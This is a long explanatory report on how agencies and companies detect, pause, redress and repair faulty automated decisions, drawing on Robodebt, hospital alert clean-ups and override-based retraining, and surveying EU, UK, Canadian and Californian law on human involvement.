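| 5 of 5 | 3.8% | 8 | 59% | 50 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.5% | 1 | 43% | 80 |
| At least 11 of 12 | 0.5% | 1 | 66% | 120 |

If the agency waits for 12 appeals instead of five, another 70 people lose money, and the rule still has a one in three chance of going undetected at the first count. At £1,000 of harm each, the delay costs £70,000. The lowest trigger would produce at most about three false alarms a year. Reading five files for each, at £30 a file, would cost at most about £450 a year. The agency should use the low trigger to start an investigation and ask for more evidence before it does anything expensive.

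These chances apply if the agency counts each batch of appeals once. If it recalculates after every new appeal, each rule has many more opportunities to trigger a false alarm. The agency can then either require a longer run of successes or accept more false alarms.

Appeals against some rules also often succeed for a harmless reason, such as applicants routinely sending a document late. If 81% of appeals normally succeeded, as in Medicare Advantage, at least 11 of 12 would succeed about 30% of the time by chance. The agency could compare each rule with its own history, but then a rule that had always been wrong would look normal. It is safer to also set a fixed limit, so that somebody investigates any rule when more than, say, two-thirds of the appeals against it succeed, whatever the average is.

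A success rate would not reveal Ben's problem. The agency refused him under the general income limit, which it correctly applies to Alice and thousands of others, so his appeal and a few like it would barely change the rate for that rule. For cases like his, the agency should instead count the reasons on its forms. Three reversals in a month that all involve arrears from a former employer would be enough to make someone look for similar cases.

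### When one case is enough

Sometimes the agency shouldn't wait for a second case. Suppose the software stops a man's housing payments because it matched him to a dead person with a similar name, and he is evicted. One case is little evidence of how common the error is. But the agency knows how the match went wrong, and has no reason to think the error could happen only to him.

Whether to act now depends on how much harm another week could do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fault affects other people and that, if it does, two more families will lose their homes each week. If losing a home does £50,000 of harm, the expected harm from waiting a week is £10,000. If the software makes 100 such decisions a week, sending them all to reviewers costs £3,000. The agency should start sending them straight away, even though the reviewers will probably find that nobody else is affected.

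The same reasoning applies when a single report describes something that cannot be chance. In Boston and Nashville, one comment that an alert was appearing for every adult patient would have been enough, because anyone could check it in a minute. The agency could tell its staff to escalate a first case if the harm is severe and hard to undo, or if the cause they found would affect anyone with the same type of record. A severe case may also require a report to a regulator.

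### Who may stop the system

The alarm should go to one named person, or to a deputy when that person is away. Meta's alert went to engineers, who may not have had the authority to decide whether a cartoon broke the rules. At HMRC, many people knew about the phone calls from claimants, but no single senior official was responsible for the operation.

This person should be able to pause a rule without permission from anyone who depends on its output. The head of operations will face a backlog if automatic refusals stop, and the finance department may already have counted the savings. Both may have useful input on the consequences and should be able to argue for an early restart. But if either can veto the pause, the rule will probably keep running while they discuss it.

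Managers may be more willing to grant this power if it has limits. The agency might let the duty officer pause one rule for ten working days, after which a director must extend or end the pause in writing. A director who ends it should have to cite evidence, such as a check of the decisions the agency held back. The agency should also set a deadline for the first decision and say what happens if nobody meets it. It could copy Meta and make the rule pause automatically if the duty officer has not responded within two working days.

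How an agency pauses a rule depends on the decision the rule makes. If the agency suspects that a rule produces wrongful refusals, it can hold those refusals and send them to reviewers. It should not stop deciding the applications, because people who qualify would have to wait for their money. If the rule suspends existing payments, the agency can keep paying. Wrongful grants are harder to handle, because almost all the grants may be correct. The agency could pay new applicants while it checks them, and tell them about the check.

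Pausing the rule about leaving dates would be cheap, since it refuses only about six people a week and reviewing them costs £180. Pausing a rule that refuses 100 people a week would use up the reviewers' entire capacity of about 96 cases a week. The duty officer therefore also needs either the power to decide which other cases go unreviewed or money for temporary staff.

### Finding and correcting the other cases

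A pause protects people whose cases are still to come. Suppose the rule about leaving dates has been running for two years, with nobody counting appeals, and has wrongly refused 600 people. Of these, 54 have won appeals, six have appealed and lost, and 540 have never appealed. The agency should find the 546 people whose wrongful refusals still stand.

The agency can start by listing every refusal under the rule since the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed. HMRC would have missed many people if it had counted from its first complaint, because letters had gone out before then. Meta's search was easy because it could find every post that matched one image. The agency must also look beyond the rule. If its housing benefit uses the same employer data, the same missing date may have caused refusals there.

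The list should include people who have already lost an appeal. The Colombian user had lost one, and a search that treated rejected appeals as settled would have missed that user's comment. The list should also include anyone who paid a debt without complaint or withdrew an application.

Next, the agency should correct the cases without waiting for appeals. If payroll records show that an applicant's wages stopped when he said they did, the agency can pay him without asking him anything. If the records are unclear, it can phone him. At £30 a case, checking all 546 would cost about £16,000. Some people will no longer have proof of what happened two years ago. The agency knows its original reason was unsound, so it should pay them unless it has other evidence that they did not qualify. It should also cancel any debts that followed from the mistake, as Meta did with the strikes on users' accounts.

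The agency should then send each person a letter that explains the mistake, what it has corrected and how to claim for other losses. If the letter only invites people to apply for a review, those who did not appeal the first time may not reply. The agency should tell its reviewers and helpline staff about the fault before the letters arrive, because a reviewer who does not know about it could keep rejecting appeals that involve it.

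Finally, the duty officer should record the cause, when the fault began, how many people it affected and how the agency found them. She should also record when the first warning arrived, when someone read it and when the harm stopped. In the cartoon case, these dates would show that Meta's delay came after the alert, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped much. The Board asked Meta to monitor this delay and set a target for shortening it.

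### How income averaging created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose targets rewarded staff for issuing debt notices, went wrong in a similar way, but for years. It calculated debts by *income averaging*. Tax office records showed a person's annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the difference from what the person had reported as undeclared income.

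Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she appears to have been entitled to nothing for the 13 fortnights she claimed, and so to owe A$6,500. She actually owes nothing. The annual figure is correct, but it doesn't show that she earned all the money before she claimed benefits.

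Averaging works only when income is steady, which is unlikely for someone who claims benefits for part of a year. She could disprove the debt with old payslips if she still had them, but the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

Robodebt was both a bad policy and a series of context errors. The government chose to use averaging, but fortnightly income still counted under the benefit rules, and officials used averaged income as evidence of it.

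### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated why the scheme lasted so long. The first warnings came before it started. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers. That February, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document mentioning that the law might need to change. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use income averaging, and the Commission found it misleading.

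By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and people were challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could review government decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had calculated it by averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances, but the Commission found that those decisions had not considered the legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

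The tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of these 545 cases. An alarm that only compared groups of debts might have missed this, because the same method produced them all, but an alarm with a fixed limit would have caught it. The department did not need a statistical alarm, though, because some decisions explained exactly what was wrong. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that the department could not legally enforce debts based on averaging.

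The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor stopped using the method. According to the Commission, the department felt free to reject their reasoning. Each ruling could help the person who brought the case, but other people continued to receive notices. An appeal might have produced a court judgment that the department could not ignore.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The agency could prevent this by requiring a named lawyer to respond within 28 days whenever a tribunal rejects the reasoning behind a decision, either by appealing or by applying the ruling to every similar case.

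That rule works only if the people in charge want to find out about errors. In passages quoted by Self-Employed Australia, Holmes writes of public servants who went to great lengths to please ministers looking for savings, and of dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. Another alert will not prompt people who already know about a fault to act, so someone who does not depend on the savings has to be able to stop the scheme.

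Holmes found that several outside bodies meant to provide a check, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, did nothing to hinder the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived several of their inquiries as well as the tribunal's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board was more effective in the cartoon case, although it could not order the company to change its banks either. Meta was willing to give way over one image, whereas the Australian government would have had to give up much of its expected savings.

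The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. That November, almost three years after the criticism at the end of 2016, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. If the scheme produced debts at a steady rate, about two-thirds of them came in those three years.

### Redress for Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Not everyone paid, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

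The victims had to sue to get this settlement, and those who received the first notices waited about five years for it. Money could not repair all the harm. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The Commission's report gave victims new evidence of what officials had known. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

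The Commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, one of 57 recommendations reported in The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published the results of its investigation in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), more than six years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

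## Changing the rule or model in light of overrides

Even after the agency has paid the people it wrongly refused under its rule about leaving dates, the wrongful refusals will start again if it ends the pause without changing anything. The right repair depends on why the software went wrong.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Why decisions are wrong | Repair | What the repair can break |
|---|---|---|
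| Nobody collected the fact | Ask for it or get it from another record | Forms get longer, and some answers will be wrong |
| The software misreads a field | Correct how it reads the field | Cases in which the old reading was right |
| The law or the world changed | Update the rule | Older cases that still fall under the old rule |
| The record cannot settle the question | Send these cases to reviewers | Other cases lose reviewers' time |
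| The model errs in many small ways | Retrain it | Decisions that used to be right |

If the software's data show that Ben's former employer paid him only once in 12 months, but the software still counts the payment as regular income, the agency can correct how it classifies such payments. If the record contains only a monthly total, the agency has to add a question about one-off income to its form. Without that question, retraining the model would not help, because it would still receive identical records for Alice and Ben.

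If every applicant spends 30 seconds answering a new question, 100,000 decisions a year take up about 830 hours of applicants' time, or two and a half hours for each of the roughly 330 people the question might help. That seems reasonable when a wrongful refusal does £1,000 of harm. But an agency that adds a question for every missing fact will end up with a form like the 12-page one HMRC sent Maria.

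A correction to how the software reads a field can be too broad. If the software ignored all payments from former employers, it would also ignore monthly workplace pensions and pay people whose income is over the limit. The change should cover only what the reviewers found, a single payment in 12 months. An updated rule also needs a start date, because an appeal in June may concern a decision from March, when the old rule still applied.

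Sending cases to reviewers is also the quickest temporary fix while the agency works on a permanent one. Retraining suits a model that makes many small misjudgements with no common cause, but it is the fix most likely to damage unrelated decisions because it can change every applicant's score at once.

Most of the hospital alerts described so far follow written rules, so their owners can repair them without retraining a model. Wright and colleagues collected 68 alert malfunctions from 14 American sites for their 2018 study. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in conceiving it, and new codes or terms.

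A well-designed override can show which part of a system needs repair. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a pricing system in which a language model interprets written policies and fixed code does the calculation. Staff can choose a different branch of a policy, switch to another policy, or correct the input data, and each choice indicates a different fault. The developers use the logged overrides to improve the model's instructions without changing the calculation.

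*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and AI, distinguishes overrides that improve a decision's explanation from those that replace the decision. If reviewers keep rewriting the agency's refusal letters but uphold the refusals, the agency should fix the letter template and leave the income rule as it is.

### Three repaired alerts in Boston

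Aaron and colleagues found three faulty alerts through override comments at Partners HealthCare, and what happened after the repairs shows how hard it can be to measure success. One alert concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. It was meant to appear if the potassium level was below 3.0 or if the patient's potassium had not been tested in 90 days. When a laboratory entered text instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a sample spoiled by burst blood cells, the alert appeared even for patients whose potassium was normal.

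The hospital's team changed the rule to respond only to a number below 3.0, and weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. If the new rule works exactly as described, it no longer reminds doctors to test patients who have gone 90 days without a result. A patient whose only sample was spoiled may also need a new test. The change clearly removed many false alerts, but some of the 503 weekly alerts it eliminated may have been useful. The team could find out by reading the charts of a sample of patients who would have triggered the old rule but not the new one.

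The second alert was the one that recommended a beta blocker to patients already taking carvedilol. Before the researchers investigated, the team had added the missing drug class to the rule, so that it covered similar drugs too. But the team had also made several other changes to the rule, so nobody could tell how much difference this one made.

The third repair was meant to stop the reminder about cyclosporine blood tests from appearing for patients who used the drug only as eye drops. The number of alerts did not fall significantly, perhaps because these patients had accounted for few of them. The repair could still have worked perfectly for them, which could be checked by counting their alerts. There should now be none.

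### Why raw overrides make poor training data

Retraining needs examples labeled with the right answers. Overrides are a convenient but imperfect source, since each one pairs a record with a person's decision. They exist only for reviewed cases, and the reviewers have usually seen the software's answer before giving their own. In the earlier example, 900 of the 2,100 overrides were mistakes, so 43% would give the model a wrong answer to learn from. Treating every upheld refusal as correct would add another 800 errors.

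Users may override a recommendation without disagreeing with it. Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 kidney-disease alerts studied by Samal and colleagues. In 650 of those overrides (88%), they postponed the decision, saying they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A model trained to treat these overrides as rejections would learn that the recommended drugs were wrong for patients whose doctors had not yet decided.

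*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from doctors' overrides, warns of *suppression bias*. A doctor may override a good recommendation because it is difficult to carry out, and a model trained on her overrides will stop recommending it. The same could happen if the agency's software advised reviewers to phone employers and busy reviewers skipped the calls. Its proposed remedy is to estimate how good a recommendation is separately from how able the person was to follow it.

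### Making the labels more reliable

The agency should start with a blind second review of the overrides. Suppose the second reviewers are right 90% of the time, whether or not the first reviewer was. They would confirm 1,080 of the 1,200 good overrides and 90 of the 900 bad ones. Errors would make up about 8% of the confirmed overrides, compared with 43% of all overrides. At £30 a case, checking all 2,100 would cost £63,000. If second reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as first reviewers, more errors will remain.

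Next, the agency needs examples from the 17,900 refusals that reviewers upheld, because 800 of those were wrong. A random sample of one in 20 would contain 895 cases, about 40 of them wrong. Without it, the model would learn nothing from the errors reviewers miss.

The combined examples now exaggerate how often the software is wrong. If the adjudicators made no mistakes, 1,240 of the 2,995 cases, or 41%, would be wrongful refusals, compared with 10% of all refusals. The agency can correct this by giving each case a weight equal to

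*1 / the chance that the case entered the training data*

Each override counts once because all of them were included, while each sampled refusal counts 20 times because it had a one in 20 chance of being selected. The weighted total is 1,200 + 40 × 20 = 2,000 wrongful refusals out of 20,000, which is the right proportion. If reviewers see only some refusals, the weights must also account for the chance of review.

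Weighting fails for cases that had no chance of entering the data. If workers at a child-welfare hotline always set aside a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes for those calls to weight. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) suggests learning from the workers' decisions where they agree with each other, and from outcomes elsewhere.

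They tested this on 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County hotline between 2010 and 2014, before the county had a risk tool that could influence its workers. The records usually showed one worker's decision per call, so the method has to estimate agreement indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict from the record whether workers would investigate a call.
2. Select the calls for which it predicts one of the two decisions with at least 95% probability.
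3. Estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and drop the calls for which one or a few workers drive the prediction.
4. Train a final model on the workers' decisions for the calls that pass both tests, and on recorded outcomes for the others.

The recorded outcome was whether the county removed the child from home within two years. Workers look for a wider range of risks, many of which the county can reduce without separating the family. A model trained only on removals predicted them better than a model trained only on workers' decisions, but was worse at identifying families who later received services or whose allegations an investigator confirmed. The combined model predicted removals about as well as the removals model and was better at identifying those families. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the models only on calls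 the county had investigated.

Agreement is useful only if people agree for good reasons. British officials who followed the flawed guidance on carers, for example, would have agreed with each other. In simulations with emergency patients, De-Arteaga and colleagues scored models by AUC, the measure used earlier to compare rankings of faulty alerts. When half of the 20 simulated experts turned away every woman, the combined model scored 0.816, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model trained on outcomes alone. When all 20 did so, its score fell to 0.602, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

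A model trained with this method cannot learn about facts missing from the record. If reviewers phone employers, they will pay some applicants whose records match Ben's and refuse others. No model can then predict their decision from the record with 95% confidence, so these cases fail the test for agreement. The model therefore doesn't learn a false pattern from them, but the agency still has to collect the missing fact.

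### When the model shapes its own training data

The agency will find it harder than Allegheny County did to identify decisions that no software has influenced. Suppose it trains a new model on last year's reviews without checking them. The 800 wrongful refusals that reviewers upheld are included as correct answers, and the new model refuses similar applicants with 97% confidence. This exceeds the earlier threshold of 92%, so the agency now issues those refusals without review. Nobody overrides them, so the next round of training data contains even more examples of the same mistake. The override rate also falls, and the agency may conclude that the software has improved.

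Reviewers' standards can shift too. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that a tool that predicts removals could lead hotline workers to investigate mainly the families whom the county is likely to separate. Those decisions could then train the next model. Outcomes are not always a reliable check, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. If a doctor withdraws treatment because she expects a patient to die, his death will seem to confirm her prediction.

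To weaken this loop, the agency can have reviewers decide some randomly chosen cases before they see the software's answer, and mark those decisions in the log. If this adds ten minutes to each of 500 reviews a year, it adds up to about 83 hours. The agency can then train the software on these decisions, or at least use them to check whether reviewers and the software are drifting in the same direction. It should also keep investigating a random sample of the refusals that nobody reviews.

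### Testing a change before release

A change can fix the cases that prompted it and cause errors in others. Suppose the agency changes its software to ignore single payments from former employers. Of the 330 people wrongly refused because of such payments, the new version would have paid 300. A test on those 330 cases alone would show a success rate of 91%. But a test on all of last year's refusals might show that the new version would also have paid 150 people the agency had rightly refused because they had started new jobs. The agency could avoid most of these errors by also checking for current wages.

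When the agency replays past cases through a changed rule or model, it should include cases the old version got right, and grants as well as refusals. It should use audited cases where possible, because otherwise it will count the new version as wrong whenever its result differs from an old mistaken decision. Replaying cannot test a new question on the form, since past applicants never answered it. The agency would have to phone some of them or try the form on new applicants.

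An organization that changes a rule or model in light of overrides should also compare how the change affects different groups. In simulations by De-Arteaga and colleagues, learning from experts shifted the gap in selection rates between women and men by 10 to 21 percentage points when only some experts, or only some of their decisions, were biased. The shift was 59 points when every expert turned away all women. A large shift is a reason to investigate but does not prove bias, because correcting an error that mostly affected one group should also change the gap.

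*REPORT-OPS* (2026) applies similar checks to software that writes reports about high-performance computers. When a reviewer finds a fault, a language model traces it to a stage of the process, proposes a change, and specifies when the change should apply. For example, if the software explained how heavily a computer was used without checking the queue of waiting jobs, the change would require queue data only for questions about causes. A person can approve or reject the proposal but not rewrite it, and an approved change must then pass tests for new faults.

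After the replay, the agency can run the new version on live cases without acting on its answers. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a hospital alert for sinus infections that first ran without being shown to clinicians. It would have appeared 3,137 times in that period. After the hospital switched it on, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. The share who received other supportive care did not change significantly, which suggests that the alert caused the increase rather than a general improvement in care.

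A silent run shows how often a new version would act and on whom, but not how people will respond. Clinicians bypassed the live sinus alert 58 times, and in 47 of those cases they prescribed something other than the best option.

Once the change is live, the agency should check decisions about the people it was meant to help. Every four weeks, the old software would wrongly refuse about 25 applicants who had received a single payment from a former employer. If the repair works as well as it did in the replay, that number should fall to two or three. The agency could tell within a month whether the repair had worked if it investigated every refusal in this group. The total number of refusals would change too little to show this. The agency should also check some granted applications in the same group and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

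The agency's choice of what to measure matters as much as when it measures. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (2020) reports that a redesigned alert appeared 42,527 times a week, up from 12,872. Staff still clicked on its link 0.67 times per patient, so the additional alerts didn't prompt more people to act.

*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (2021) gives firmer evidence from a randomised comparison of a redesigned alert recommending beta blockers with a commercial one. Clinicians engaged with 62% of the redesigned alerts and 28% of the commercial ones instead of dismissing them outright. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial ones. The redesign helped, but counting only dismissals would have greatly overestimated how often it changed a patient's treatment.

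### Results from hospital clean-ups

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center invited its clinicians to repair alerts through a programme called Clickbusters. Participants followed a ten-step procedure that included reading override comments, testing each change and monitoring it afterwards. The hospital awarded points for completed work and gave the winners a trophy. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 participants reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts in two rounds of about three months each. They modified 42, turned off ten and left 32 unchanged.

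The hospital had been showing staff about 488,000 alerts a week, and they accepted 1.5% of them. The programme cut the weekly number by about 71,000, or 15%. A single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for about 41,000 of that reduction. The other repairs together removed about 6% of the original total, which is probably a better guide to what the agency could expect if it has no single unnecessary alert that appears so often.

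McCoy and colleagues adjusted for unrelated changes, such as the pandemic, by looking at alerts that nobody had modified. If those appeared 20% less often after a round, they attributed only 80% of the fall in the repaired alerts to the programme. This is correct for alerts that were turned off, but it overstates the effect of modifying an alert. Suppose a modified alert falls from 100 a week to 60, when it would have fallen to 80 anyway. The repair removed 20 alerts a week, but the formula gives 32, which is 80% of the 40-alert fall. This should not change the overall result much, since more than half of the reduction came from one alert that the hospital turned off.

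The programme took some participants two hours and others 20 or more. McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether patients benefited. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, mentions a larger reduction of 75% at one academic hospital that withdrew and redesigned its alerts. Staff there had been receiving an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Reducing alerts gives staff more time for the important ones, provided those are kept.

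### Using corrections to improve language models

Companies have begun to collect corrections to language-model systems during ordinary work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which a model helped customer-support staff answer questions. Staff chose between pairs of suggested replies, recorded whether they used a suggestion and why, marked whether the information behind it was relevant, and reported missing information. The last two kinds of feedback are the most useful for context errors because they can show that a bad reply came from a gap in the company's records rather than from the model's writing.

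The pilot improved the system's search for relevant information by 11.7% on one measure and 14.8% on another. Helpfulness ratings rose by 8.4%, and staff used suggestions 4.5% more often. The time between retrainings fell from months to weeks. Greater use of suggestions is weak evidence that they were right, since staff may have grown used to accepting them. Faster retraining lets the company correct errors sooner, but it would also speed up the loop in which a model learns from people it has influenced.

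Few users report errors. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) collected 495 examples of negative feedback in three months from an NVIDIA assistant that served more than 30,000 employees, fewer than two for every 100 employees. They used feedback to find and repair faults. One repair replaced the model that routed questions within the system with one about a tenth of its size. The smaller model routed questions correctly 96% of the time and cut the delay by 70%. NVIDIA released its changes in stages, which limits the damage if a repair based on so few complaints turns out to be wrong.

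A specific correction can help even when the model could have found the error itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into answers, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial point. On difficult questions, a large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. A small model improved from 49.2% to 80.8%. Feedback may matter more for context errors like Ben's, because a model can't learn the reason for a payment by rereading a file that doesn't include it.

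In *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) argues that when an expert corrects an AI assistant, the correction usually disappears at the end of the session and the error returns. Tools for saving corrections exist, but he thinks organisations also need to record where each correction came from, check whether the error recurs, watch for side effects and delete outdated corrections. He provides no measurements but describes cases from his own work, including one in which a safeguard gradually began to cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

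Ordinary rules need the same maintenance. Aaron and colleagues point out that a software upgrade or a new drug code can break a working rule or fix a broken one. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that the Mayo Clinic team concluded from its study of alerts that each alert needs someone responsible for it after release. The agency could give every repair an owner and a review date, and keep the cases that prompted it as a permanent test. If a later update makes the software count Ben's £1,800 as regular income again, the test will fail before the agency refuses anyone.

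## What the law requires

When the agency pays Ben after his appeal, looks for others like him and repairs its software, it may be doing its legal duty or a good deal more. That depends on the country, the kind of decision and often on whether a person took a real part in it. In December 2026 the main rules stood like this:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Controllers | In force since May 2018 |
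| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Controllers | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems (EU) | Suppliers and users of the systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (EU) | Online platforms, except small ones | In force since February 2024 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | National governments, which must bind labour platforms | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
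| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Federal departments | In force since 2019 |
| Rules on automated decision technology (California) | Larger businesses | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Risk Management Framework (United States) | Nobody | Voluntary |

Data-protection law defines a controller as whoever decides why and how to process personal data. When an employer buys software to score job applicants, the employer is normally the controller and the supplier a processor acting on its instructions. If the supplier also uses the applicants' data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it covers only personal data, but an organisation that is responsible for decisions about people will usually meet it.

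### Human involvement before a decision takes effect

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly serious effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three exceptions, which apply when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. European regulators read Article 22 as a ban that applies even when nobody complains. Under their 2017 guidelines, it still covers a decision that receives only token human review.

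A company that only produces a score can still fall under the ban on solely automated decisions, even if someone else makes the final decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have argued that the bank made the decision, and the bank could have argued that its loan officer did. The court did not specify how much other evidence a bank must consider before it no longer draws strongly on a score.

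In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also have confirmed that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Rijo wrote in October 2026 that the Commission had tried to move away from reading the article as a ban, and he still gave the original rules as the law. The proposal was separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties.

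Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22 with four new articles, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought them into force that February. A controller may now automate most significant decisions if it provides certain safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that automated disability benefit decisions without claimants' consent would need both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest.

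The new Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions fall outside the equivalent rules if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that wording, the opportunity would be enough even if the reviewer never used it.

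The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the stricter test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should assess the decision while she can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits, and take the relevant data into account. She has to do this for every decision. Designing the software beforehand or typing in the data does not count. The controller should also keep a record of what she did.

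HMRC says staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand, but that would not settle the question under this test, because the staff had little to consider except the travel match. The invented agency reviews 5,000 of its 100,000 decisions before they take effect, and the ICO says that spot checks do not cover the cases nobody checked. Granting a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing one does, so the agency would owe safeguards to the people affected by the other 95,000 decisions.

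The refusal seems to fall within the law, because the software had to judge whether Ben's £1,800 was regular income, and that judgement, which it got wrong, seems to be an evaluation of his personal data. The agency might reply that its software makes no decisions about income and only applies a limit of £1,500 a month. According to the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision of its own, and the limit looks like such a rule. The draft does not discuss a case quite like Ben's, and a controller with a strict rule and a crude way of reading the facts could argue that its refusals fall outside the law.

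Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring or for deciding who gets public benefits, to build them so that people can understand, disregard, override and stop them. Suppliers must also make overseers aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles cover most of the practical conditions for a good override, but neither generally requires someone to look at each decision, and neither limits how many cases one person may oversee. An employer could therefore satisfy the wording by putting one well-trained person in charge of 10,000 applications.

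The Platform Work Directive is more specific than these other laws. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms, and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Overseers must have the authority to override the software, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. This is the clearest protection from blame in any of these laws. But a directive takes effect through national legislation, so a driver whose country has missed the December deadline will mostly have to rely on the GDPR for now, as the Uber and Ola drivers did.

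A Canadian federal directive sets how much human involvement an automated system needs according to its impact. Before a department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without a person at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive does not apply to provinces or private companies, and a department that underrates its system's impact will also avoid the requirement for a human decision.

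California's rules will treat a decision as automated unless a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. They cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Like the ICO, California's regulator looks at what the person does as well as their job title. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not bind a state benefits office.

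### The right to an explanation and a new decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result when an automated decision is based on a contract or their consent. Benefits agencies usually rely instead on a law that authorises the decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Someone refused benefits in the EU may therefore have to look in national benefits law for the rights that the GDPR itself gives to loan applicants.

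People also need to know what to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. For Ben, that would mean telling him that he would have qualified if the £1,800 had been a one-off payment.

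A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit it to a court or the competent authority, which decides what the person may see. Rijo reports that in May of that year an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. It is still uncertain how to explain a model with thousands of inputs in terms that are both accurate and useful to the person.

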